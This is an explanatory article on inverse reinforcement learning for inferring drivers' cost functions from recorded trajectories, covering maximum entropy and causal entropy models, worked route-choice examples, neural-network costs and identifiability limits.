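# Inverse reinforcement learning of driver cost functions from recorded trajectories

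## Inferring costs from driving instead of copying it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a cost function that would explain recorded behaviour. A cost function assigns a number to each way of doing something, with lower numbers being better. For driving, the number might depend on travel time, left turns, hard braking and the distance to the car ahead. IRL works in the opposite direction from ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function (a cost function with its sign reversed) and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Engineers use the inferred cost function to predict what other drivers will do and to choose the motions of self-driving cars. Some researchers also interpret it as a description of what drivers want, which requires much stronger evidence from the data.

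### Two drivers

For a driver crossing a city to the airport, the state is the road segment she is on, the actions are the turns open to her at the next junction, and the trajectory is the sequence of segments from home to the terminal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled route choice this way in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treated the destination as a state where no further cost accrues, and assumed that the same preferences apply whatever the destination.

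A second driver is following a lorry on a motorway. His state is his speed, the gap to the lorry and the difference between their speeds. His action is an acceleration, and his trajectory is a record of his state and action several times a second. For either driver, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory: minutes and left turns for the first driver, the gap and the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) for the second. Most early work assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of features,

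$$c(\tau) = w_1 f_1(\tau) + w_2 f_2(\tau) + \dots = w \cdot f(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory and the weights $w$ hold all the trade-offs.

### From cost to behaviour and back

The forward problem is to find the cheapest trajectory once the weights are known. For routes, standard shortest-path algorithms such as Dijkstra's and A* do this. For the motion of a vehicle over the next few seconds, Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, give the usual form: choose controls $u_t$ (acceleration and steering) to minimise

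$$c(\tau) = g(x_T) + \sum_{t<T} \ell_t(x_t, u_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the vehicle's state at step $t$, $\ell_t$ is the cost of that step and $g$ is the cost of the state in which the plan ends. The states must obey the vehicle's dynamics, stay within its limits and lie in free space. That last condition excludes collisions outright, so $c$ need not put a price on them. A cost can therefore work well in such a planner and contain almost nothing about crashes.

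The inverse problem is to infer a driver's costs from the choices she makes. Suppose the airport driver can choose between a 12-minute route with three left turns and a 14-minute route with none, and she takes the longer one. If she is minimising a weighted sum of minutes and left turns, three left turns count for at least two minutes, or 40 seconds each. On another day she accepts one left turn to save 90 seconds, so a left turn counts for at most 90 seconds. These two trips put bounds on a trade-off she may never have put into words, but they don't determine its exact value.

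But doubling both weights fits her choices equally well. Setting both to zero also fits, because every route then has zero cost and any route she takes is among the lowest-cost ones. Suppose that on a third day she makes two left turns to save one minute, which implies that she would accept at most 30 seconds of extra driving to avoid each turn. Now only zero weights fit all three trips. Real drivers are often inconsistent in this way.

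### Copying the driver

The obvious alternative to inferring a cost is behaviour cloning, which trains a model by supervised learning to output the action that the human took. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes the steps: collect demonstrations, pick a type of model such as a neural network, pick a loss that measures how far the model's actions are from the expert's, and adjust the model until the loss is small. This requires no planner and no theory of what the driver wants. It works tolerably well for simple tasks like car-following on freeways, where recordings can cover most combinations of gap and speed.

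A model trained to copy recorded driving runs into trouble when it drives the car itself. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and pointing one degree off the direction of its lane drifts sideways by about half a metre every second. Human drivers correct such drifts early, so the recordings contain few examples of a car well off centre and still heading outwards. The model's next action there is close to a guess, and a bad guess takes the car into a state that is even rarer in the recordings. The states a model encounters when it drives therefore differ from the states it learned from, a mismatch that Gammelli and colleagues call covariate shift. Engineers have known about this problem since the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau trained ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. The human driver it learned from never strayed far from the path, and so never demonstrated how to get back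 to it.

The best-known remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which the learned policy drives, an expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the model trains again on the enlarged dataset. This requires an expert who can label new states, which an archive of recorded trajectories does not provide.

### The case for learning a cost

A planner that uses a learned cost can recompute its trajectory from wherever the car is. If the cost rises with distance from the lane's centre, the lowest-cost trajectory from a metre off centre leads back towards it, even if no driver demonstrated that manoeuvre. This is an advantage over cloning, but it depends on the distance feature having the right shape beyond the range of the data. Recordings of cars that stay within 30 centimetres of the centre provide little evidence of what the cost should be at two metres.

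A cost is also compact, but it is hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the curb and pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. They say that, although they drive competently, they could not confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right, whereas IRL learns them from examples of driving.

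Then there is transfer to new places. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. A clone may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which is no help at an intersection the expert never visited. A learned cost can instead capture a preference for faster roads or fewer stop signs, and those exist everywhere. Two early experiments give this some support:

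- Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned costs for outdoor robots from example paths in one region of a map, then ran a planner in a region that they had held out. Examples that kept to the road produced road-keeping routes, and examples that suggested stealth produced stealthy ones. The comparison was by eye.
- Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran policies from several learning methods on a stretch of simulated highway that was absent from the training data.

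Finally, engineers can read and dispute the weights in a cost function, such as one that makes a left turn equivalent to 40 seconds of travel time. They can hardly do this with the parameters of a neural network.

The general claim behind this approach goes back to Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Learning from humans*, an article in The Gradient, quotes them as calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but adds the condition that we have the *right* reward function. A cost that merely reproduces behaviour on the recorded roads is not guaranteed to be robust or transferable.

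### From Kalman to maximum margin planning

Control engineers posed the inverse problem first. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman asked for which cost functions a given control law is optimal. To get a complete answer, he considered only linear systems with constant coefficients, linear feedback, a single control, measurable state variables and quadratic costs. Under those assumptions, a stable law is optimal exactly when a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Roughly, this means the feedback must reduce the effects of variation in the system's components.

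Without restrictions of this kind the question is empty. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, point out that a suitable loss function makes any control system optimal, even an unstable one. They then tried the method on people, using published models of operators who watched an error on a display and moved a control to cancel it. In the simplest case the error $x$ follows $\dot{x} = -ax + u$ and the operator responds with $u = -Kx$. If the operator is minimising $\int (Qx^2 + u^2)\,dt$, then

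$$Q = K(K + 2a).$$

The measured strength of the response, $K$, determines the weight $Q$ that the operator puts on error, but only because the weight on control effort is fixed at one. For larger systems there were still too few equations to find all the weights, so Obermayer and Muckler had to assume that the cost contained no cross-terms between state variables.

Some of the weights still came out negative, which would mean that the operators preferred larger errors. In one data source, this happened in all eight sets of measurements. Obermayer and Muckler suggest that the operators may have been responding to quantities that the fitted models left out, or that the quadratic form was wrong, since a method that assumes squared error can misclassify someone who minimises absolute error as non-optimal. The weights inferred for a driver can be wrong in the same way if the list of features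 omits something the driver responds to.

Ng and Russell moved the problem into Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which each action leads to the next state with some probability. They characterised all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. This set is large and always includes the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. They proposed heuristics for choosing among these functions, favouring the one under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the most. A computer can solve the resulting problem efficiently, but a driver's real cost function need not be the one that maximises this difference.

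Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward. For each policy $\pi$ they computed its feature expectations, the average total of each feature along its trajectories,

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big],$$

where $\phi(s_t)$ holds the features of the state at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, below one, makes later steps count for less. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. So a policy whose feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's satisfies

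$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \le \epsilon$$

for every $w$ of length at most one, where $\mu_E$ stands for the expert's feature expectations. The unknown weights drop out. The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy, finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is at most $\epsilon$.

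Abbeel and Ng state that matching feature expectations need not recover the expert's reward. It does not single out one policy either. The output can be a mixture of policies, with one chosen at random, according to fixed weights, before each trip. Suppose one driver always keeps a two-second gap, while a mixture keeps one second on half its trips and three seconds on the rest. Both average two seconds, so if average gap is the only feature that concerns following distance, the match is perfect even though the mixture tailgates on half its trips. The guarantee still holds because it covers rewards built from the listed features, and it weakens as the expert's reward depends more on anything those features leave out.

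Maximum margin planning, the method of Ratliff and colleagues, rules out the zero solution more directly. In terms of cost, it asks that the demonstrated trajectory $\tau^*$ beat every alternative $\tau$ by a margin:

$$w \cdot f(\tau^*) \le w \cdot f(\tau) - L(\tau) + \zeta.$$

Here $L(\tau)$ measures how far the alternative departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. The slack $\zeta$ permits violations but is penalized, so the method favors small weights that need little slack. Zero weights now incur a penalty, since they need as much slack as the largest $L$. The airport driver's third trip no longer forces the weights to zero, because the slack allows for it.

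Researchers disagree about how well this method handles imperfect drivers. Gammelli and colleagues consider it a strength that the method still returns informative weights when the expert errs. Ziebart and colleagues object that it suffers when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which they say happens quite often. Slack guarantees an answer, but the engineer chooses the penalty on slack and the definition of $L$, and both choices affect the weights. The method also assigns no probabilities to trajectories, so it cannot represent a driver who splits her trips evenly between two routes. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model assigns exponentially lower probabilities to higher-cost trajectories instead of treating them as mistakes.

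### Three aims, and how to test them

People fit cost functions to recorded driving to predict drivers, to control a car, or to learn what drivers value. Researchers have long recognised that these goals are distinct. In their 2007 work on Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir separate cases where the goal is to learn the reward itself from cases where it is only to find a good policy. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list imitation, modelling other agents, and the scientific study of behaviour as distinct motives.

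The natural check for prediction is an open-loop test, in which the model predicts recorded behaviour and its outputs don't affect what happens next. Ziebart and colleagues withheld a set of real trips, gave the model each trip's origin and destination, and measured how much of the actual route it predicted. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but it doesn't measure compounding error. A clone that is slightly wrong at every step can still score well, because the recording returns it to the human's path each time.

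Control should be tested in closed loop, where the model's own actions determine what it faces next. A small steering error leaves the car in a different place a second later, and the model has to continue from there. An open-loop test can also mark down good driving. A planner that waits behind a parked van loses marks if the recorded driver went round it, though the planner may have driven well.

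Learning what drivers value is harder, because it requires an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that most IRL algorithms rely on one of three such assumptions, all of which essentially treat people as noisily optimal, and that these will be wrong in most real situations. Suppose the man behind the lorry keeps a one-second gap because he is tired. A method that assumes he is roughly optimal will infer a cost function that favours short gaps. That function may predict his next trip very well, and a car that minimises it may follow lorries smoothly at one second in a closed-loop test. If the tests score only resemblance to human driving, neither will reveal the error. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as how he drives when rested, what gap he says he would like, or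 how often drivers at that distance crash.

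## The maximum entropy model and how it is fitted

Many patterns of driving can match a driver's average features, as Abbeel and Ng's method requires, and some of them are absurd. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month of trips. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

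### Choosing among the distributions that match

The maximum entropy model is the distribution over trajectories that matches the observed feature counts and, among all those that do, has the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution $P$,

$$H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau),$$

measures how evenly it spreads probability. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The model that drives in circles has very low entropy, because it packs a month of interstate driving into one trip.

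Ziebart and colleagues took the maximum entropy principle from a 1957 paper by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. They argue that any other distribution that matches the feature counts would favour some trajectories over others without any basis in the features. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification, which treats prediction as a game. An adversary picks the true distribution from all those consistent with the counts, and the penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Predicting with the maximum entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected penalty.

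The formula follows in a few lines. Let $\tilde f$ be the average feature counts of the recorded trips. The problem is to maximise $H(P)$ subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$. Attaching a multiplier to each constraint ($w$ for the features, $\lambda$ for the total) gives

$$\Lambda = H(P) - w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) - \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

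Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\tau) - 1 - w\cdot f(\tau) - \lambda = 0$, and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{-w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{-w\cdot f(\tau')}.$$

The exponent is the negative of the weighted-sum cost $c(\tau)$, and the partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

This problem is stated without a cost function. Solving it yields the weights, which are the multipliers that enforce the match. Gleave and Toyer think it is only "(somewhat)" justified to interpret such multipliers as the weights of a reward function, and their justification is that the equations for the model's policy resemble those of ordinary planning. This mathematical resemblance is not evidence about how drivers think.

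Under this model, trajectories with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. Every trajectory has a nonzero probability, so one odd trip no longer forces the weights to zero. If all the weights are zero, the model now predicts that drivers pick routes completely at random, which the data can refute.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

In practice, engineers fit the weights by making the recorded trips as probable as possible. The average loss per trip is the negative log-likelihood,

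$$\ell(w) = w\cdot\tilde f + \log Z(w),$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla \ell(w) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau),$$

the observed feature counts minus the counts that the model expects. If the model expects more left turns than the drivers made, the gradient for left turns is negative, and a step downhill raises their cost. At the minimum the two sets of counts agree. So maximum likelihood and maximum entropy lead to the same weights, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matched features carries over.

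The problem is also convex when each turn leads to one known road segment, as on a road network. The second derivatives of $\ell$ form the covariance matrix of the features under the model. This matrix is positive semidefinite, so $\ell$ never curves downwards and gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The loss can still be flat in some directions. For example, if the features include distance in both miles and kilometres, the data determine only their combined effect.

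An exact match is not always desirable. Ziebart and colleagues gave each road segment its own feature to represent whatever the map leaves out, but warned that a model with enough features may just reproduce its training routes. They added a penalty on the squared weights, which keeps the weights smaller but makes the match less exact.

### Three routes to the airport

Suppose drivers have three routes to the airport and use them in these proportions:

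| Minutes | Left turns | Share of trips | Cost above the 10-minute route | $e^{-\text{extra cost}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 40% | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 0 | 10% | 1.61 | 0.2 |

If the drivers shared one cost function and never made mistakes, all three routes would need to have the same cost, which is again possible only if all the weights are zero.

The maximum entropy model uses the ratios of the shares instead. With $w_m$ for a minute and $w_l$ for a left turn,

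$$2w_m - 2w_l = \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.223, \qquad 3w_m - w_l = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 1.386.$$

The solution is $w_m \approx 0.637$ and $w_l \approx 0.526$, so a left turn is equivalent to about 0.83 minutes, or 50 seconds, of travel time. These weights produce the last two columns of the table. The final column sums to 2.0, and dividing each entry by that total gives the observed shares.

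Gradient descent reaches the same weights less directly. The drivers average 11.3 minutes and 1.9 left turns. With zero weights, the model gives each route a probability of one third, so its averages are 12.33 minutes and 1.33 left turns. The first step correctly raises the weight on minutes, but it also makes the weight on left turns negative, because the model's average for left turns is too low. As the weight on minutes grows, the 10-minute route, which has three left turns, becomes more probable. The model's average for left turns then exceeds the drivers', and the weight on left turns rises above zero.

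Doubling both weights leaves a left turn equivalent to 50 seconds but changes the predicted shares to roughly 60%, 38% and 2%. The overall size of the weights therefore measures how consistently drivers choose lower-cost routes.

The weights also depend on which alternatives the engineer counts. Suppose the 12-minute route is really two routes along parallel streets, with identical times and turns, and drivers split their 40% evenly between them. The average features stay the same. Any division of the 40% would match them, and the even split has the highest entropy. But the refitted weights are 0.118 per minute and −0.341 per left turn, which would mean that drivers prefer turning left, even though only the list of alternatives has changed. This matters in practice because Ziebart and colleagues compared each taxi trip with a limited class of "reasonably good" routes, mainly to save computing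 time.

### Adding up routes without listing them

The gradient requires expected feature counts, which are sums over every possible route. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is infeasible for a city. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the counts by dynamic programming, with two passes over the network.

Suppose the 10- and 12-minute routes share a first leg from home to the station, which takes four minutes and has one left turn. From the station, one road takes six minutes with two left turns and the other takes eight minutes with none. The 15-minute route leaves home by a different road.

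The backward pass computes, for each place $s$, the total weight $Z(s)$ of all the ways to get from there to the destination:

$$Z(\text{destination}) = 1, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a e^{-c(s,a)}\, Z(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the place that action $a$ leads to. All routes that begin with the same road share the factor $e^{-c(s,a)}$, so the algorithm can multiply by it once instead of once per route. With the fitted weights, the two roads from the station contribute 0.00763 and 0.00610, so $Z(\text{station}) = 0.01373$. The leg from home to the station has a factor of 0.04618, which makes the station side worth $0.04618 \times 0.01373 = 0.000634$. The 15-minute road adds 0.000070, so $Z(\text{home})$ is about 0.000705.

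These totals give the policy directly:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{-c(s,a)}\, Z(s')}{Z(s)}.$$

A driver leaving home heads for the station with probability 0.9. At the station, she takes the six-minute road with probability 0.56.

The forward pass sends one trip from home through the network according to this policy. On average, 0.9 of a trip reaches the station, where it splits into 0.5 on the six-minute road and 0.4 on the eight-minute road. The remaining 0.1 takes the 15-minute route. The expected time is $0.9\times4 + 0.5\times6 + 0.4\times8 + 0.1\times15 = 11.3$ minutes, and the expected number of left turns is $0.9\times1 + 0.5\times2 = 1.9$. Both match the observed averages, so the gradient is zero and the fitting is finished.

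Real road networks have loops, so the backward pass has to sweep over the whole network repeatedly until the totals stop changing. Each sweep spreads information only one road segment further from the destination. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Google researchers therefore start each segment at the cost of its lowest-cost route to the destination, which a shortest-path search finds quickly. This made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy. They also work with logarithms throughout, because the totals become extremely small far from the destination.

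Predicting a single route needs neither pass, since the lowest-cost route is also the most probable. For vehicle motion, positions and speeds vary continuously, so the partition function is an integral. Methods such as the one in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimate it from sampled trajectories.

### When the sum over routes is infinite

A network with loops contains infinitely many routes, because a driver can repeat a loop any number of times. Longer routes are more numerous, but each has a smaller weight, so the sum of the weights is finite only if the weights shrink fast enough to offset the growing number of routes.

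Suppose every road segment leads to two others and costs $c$ to drive. Each additional segment doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by $e^{-c}$, so the sum of the route weights is finite only if $2e^{-c} < 1$. This requires $c$ to exceed 0.69, not just 0. With the cost weight of 0.637 per minute from the airport example, a 20-second city block costs only 0.21, and the sum over such a grid would be infinite. Cost weights that fit three chosen routes perfectly can therefore give an infinite sum on the full street map.

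The general condition depends on a matrix $B$ with one row and one column for each segment other than the destination. Its entry $B_{ij}$ is $e^{-c_{ij}}$ if a driver can go from segment $i$ to segment $j$, and zero otherwise. The Google researchers prove that the loss is finite when the largest eigenvalue of $B$ is below one and infinite when it is above one. They don't settle the case where it equals one. Computing that eigenvalue for a large network can take a lot of computation, but it can't exceed the largest row sum of $B$. So if every row of $B$ sums to less than one, the loss is finite.

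The Google researchers saw the loss spike during training when costs came close to zero. Ziebart and colleagues had noted in 2008 that the partition function can diverge even if every segment has a positive cost, but that it must converge at the best-fitting weights if all the recorded trips reach their destinations in finitely many steps. The risk is therefore that too large a step during training lands on weights with an infinite loss. For weighted-sum costs, the Google researchers prove that the permitted weights form a convex set, so all points on a straight line between two permitted sets of weights are also permitted. They kept training stable by carefully choosing the starting weights, step sizes and stopping rules.

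### Label bias

An older model assigns probabilities to individual actions, assuming that a driver at junction $s$ chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-C(s,a)}$, where $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking that action and then following the cheapest route to the destination. Ramachandran and Amir used this assumption in their Bayesian method.

Ziebart and colleagues compare the maximum entropy model with an action-by-action model, using three routes of equal cost from A to B. Two of the routes share a road before they part, and the third is separate from the start. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Its probabilities also change for the return trip from B to A, although the roads and their costs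 are the same.

This effect is called label bias, a term from research on models that label sequences such as the words in a sentence. At each junction, a route competes only with the alternatives there, not with routes that branched off earlier. A route through many junctions loses probability at each one, so the best route may not be the most probable. With the fitted weights from the airport example, an action-by-action model would give the 15-minute route 17% of trips instead of 10%. This model is also harder to fit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues note in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that its likelihood is not convex, so the search for weights can stop at a local optimum.

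Giving equal routes equal shares is not always realistic either. If the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most people would call them one route. A 50% share for each real alternative then seems more plausible than two thirds for the pair and one third for the other route. The maximum entropy model avoids label bias by treating every distinct route as a separate option, which is also why the parallel streets distorted the airport weights. The Google researchers suspect that drivers do something in between, comparing all routes over the next stretch of road and relying on a rougher estimate beyond it.

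### When outcomes are random

On a map, turning right always leads to the same street. In traffic, the lorry ahead may or may not brake, so one action can have several outcomes. For such cases Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation in 2008, which multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its random outcomes:

$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{e^{-c(\tau)}}{Z} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

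They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show what goes wrong when the effect is large, using an example in which an agent chooses between a safe path and a risky shortcut. In a driving version, one route might take 12 minutes, while a shortcut over a level crossing takes 8 minutes if the barrier is up and 40 if it is down. If the two are equally likely, the shortcut averages 24 minutes, so a sensible driver avoids it.

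At a weight of 0.637 per minute, the approximation gives 86% of the probability to crossing with the barrier up. No driver could achieve that, because the barrier is up only half the time. The formula treats a raised barrier as something the driver can choose for a fixed penalty of $\log 2$, or 0.69 units of cost, and saving four minutes reduces the cost by far more than that. The same error prevents the method from fitting a careful driver who takes the 12-minute route on 95% of trips. If time is the only feature, no weight makes the approximation give that route a probability of more than about 58%.

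The correction is maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed for settings where information arrives over time. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, one from the driver's choices and one from chance. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results, an effect that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Causal entropy keeps only the part that comes from choices,

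$$H_{\text{causal}}(\pi) = E\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where each choice depends on what the driver knows at the time and not on how things turn out. Maximising it under the same feature constraints gives

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + E[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = -\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{V(s) - Q(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ now contains an average over outcomes, which includes the full cost of a bad outcome weighted by its probability. With a weight of 0.637 per minute, the probability of trying the level crossing drops to about 1 in 2,000. The model can now also fit the driver who avoids the crossing on 95% of trips, since a weight of 0.245 per minute reproduces her choices exactly. When outcomes are certain, $V(s)$ equals $-\log Z(s)$ and the equations reduce to the backward pass for road networks.

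In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) defend the 2008 approximation. They derive it rigorously as the distribution that matches the observed features while staying as close as possible to what chance alone would produce. They also found that the published algorithm computes its expected counts only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them, and they supply an exact version that learned better rewards in their experiments. But their derivation allows distributions over trajectories that no policy could produce, and excluding these leads to maximum causal entropy instead. That restriction seems hard to give up when modelling a car among other road users.

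In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to large populations whose members respond to one another.

### Neural-network costs

A weighted sum can't express every preference. An extra second of following distance matters a lot when the gap is one second and hardly at all when it is six, but a single weight on distance gives the extra second the same value in both cases. An engineer can add features for short gaps, but has to know in advance which ones to add.

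Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the features of a state and outputs its reward. The fitting procedure needs only one change. If $\mu_D$ holds the number of times the demonstrator visited each state, $E[\mu]$ the number that the model expects, and $r_\theta$ the rewards from a network with parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

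$$(\mu_D - E[\mu]) \cdot \frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial \theta}.$$

The forward and backward passes give the difference between how often the demonstrator visited each state and how often the model predicts it would be visited. Backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, uses this difference to update the network's parameters. The update increases the reward of states that the demonstrator visited more often than predicted. The original model is the special case in which the network has one linear layer.

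Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on artificial grids, where they could compare the recovered reward with the true one. This comparison is impossible with real drivers, whose true reward is unknown. The demonstrators acted at random 30% of the time and otherwise followed the best policy. In a grid called Objectworld, the reward was positive in cells near objects of two particular colours, negative in cells near the first colour but not the second, and zero elsewhere. The linear model could not capture this combination, but the neural network did. With enough demonstrations, the network matched the best existing method, which used Gaussian processes (a way of interpolating smoothly between examples).

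In a second grid, Binaryworld, each cell was red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four cells in the surrounding three-by-three block were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. A single cell's colour is little guide to the reward, and similar-looking blocks can have opposite rewards. The neural network recovered the pattern accurately, while the Gaussian process method smoothed the pattern and gave wrong rewards for blocks it had not seen.

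With a neural network, the loss is no longer convex in the parameters, so two training runs can end with different cost functions. Gleave and Toyer add that a nonlinear reward loses the original justification, because the fitted model is no longer the maximum entropy distribution that matches a fixed list of features, although they say it still seems to work well in practice. Neural networks also need more data. When Wulfmeier and colleagues gave the network only the raw positions of the objects, so that it had to learn distances from them, it needed more demonstrations to approach the accuracy it had reached with ready-made features.

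## What trajectories can and cannot determine

If two cost functions give every trajectory the same probability, no amount of recorded driving can distinguish them. A cost function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three obstacles to identifiability: constant rewards, rescaling, and behaviour in one environment that fits two substantively different rewards.

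The constant reward is no longer a problem under the maximum entropy model. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) argue that frequent use of the constant reward as an example has given the false impression that rewards are never identifiable.

### Costs that cancel along the way

Suppose the airport driver lives across a river from the terminal, and every sensible route crosses the only bridge once. A toll on the bridge adds the same amount to the cost of each route, so it multiplies every route's weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the partition function. Her choice of route will therefore be the same however much she dislikes the toll. The toll could affect whether she makes the trip, but recorded trips don't include the ones she decided against.

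Net climb, the metres gained minus the metres lost, has the same problem. If the airport is 30 metres higher than her home, one route may climb 80 metres over a hill and drop 50, while another rises steadily by 30. Both have a net climb of 30 metres, so the data contain no information about the weight on net climb. Total ascent is 80 metres on the first route and 30 on the second, so its weight does affect her choice. An engineer who wants to capture a dislike of hills therefore needs to use total ascent.

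Both examples are cases of potential shaping. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the cost of each step:

$$c'(s,a,s') = c(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_T$ the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

$$c'(\tau) = c(\tau) + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The total costs of all trajectories between the same endpoints therefore shift by the same amount. For net climb, the potential is height above sea level. For the bridge, it is zero on the driver's side of the river and equal to the toll on the other, so anyone who drives back gets the toll refunded. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the added term is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term to a reward never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment's dynamics (cited in Cao, Cohen and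 Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

### Why more trips may not help

If every road segment has its own free cost, trips between many different places still don't determine those costs uniquely. Potential shaping changes the cost of every route from $o$ to $d$ by the same amount, $\Phi(d) - \Phi(o)$, so the differences in cost between those routes stay the same. This holds for all origins and destinations at once, so $\Phi$ cannot be identified from any of the trips.

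In a connected city with 10,000 junctions and 25,000 one-way segments, such a model has 25,000 costs to learn. These costs can be changed in 9,999 independent ways without altering any predicted route (one for each junction, less one because only differences in potential matter). For example, if the potential is the distance east of the city's western edge, adding the change in potential along each segment to its cost penalises driving east and rewards driving west. All routes between two points cover the same net distance eastwards, so a driver with these added costs picks the same routes as one without them.

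Some assumptions remove this freedom. If both directions of every two-way street must cost the same, and two-way streets connect the whole city, then the potential must be the same everywhere and has no effect on the costs. That assumption is wrong for steep streets. Ziebart and colleagues' penalty on squared weights also selects one set of segment costs from the many that fit, but only because that set has smaller weights. Shared features are usually a better solution, since a weighted sum of minutes and left turns generally can't reproduce a potential's effect on costs.

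Kim and colleagues found a setting in which individual costs are identifiable. Each action has only one possible outcome, and every trajectory starts in the same state and lasts a fixed number of steps, but may end in any state. Under the maximum entropy model, unlimited data then determine each trajectory's total reward, up to a constant shared by all trajectories. Each total is a sum of single-step rewards, so the totals give a system of linear equations whose matrix counts how often each trajectory takes each action in each state. Without discounting, the data determine the single-step rewards, up to a constant, exactly when this matrix has full rank.

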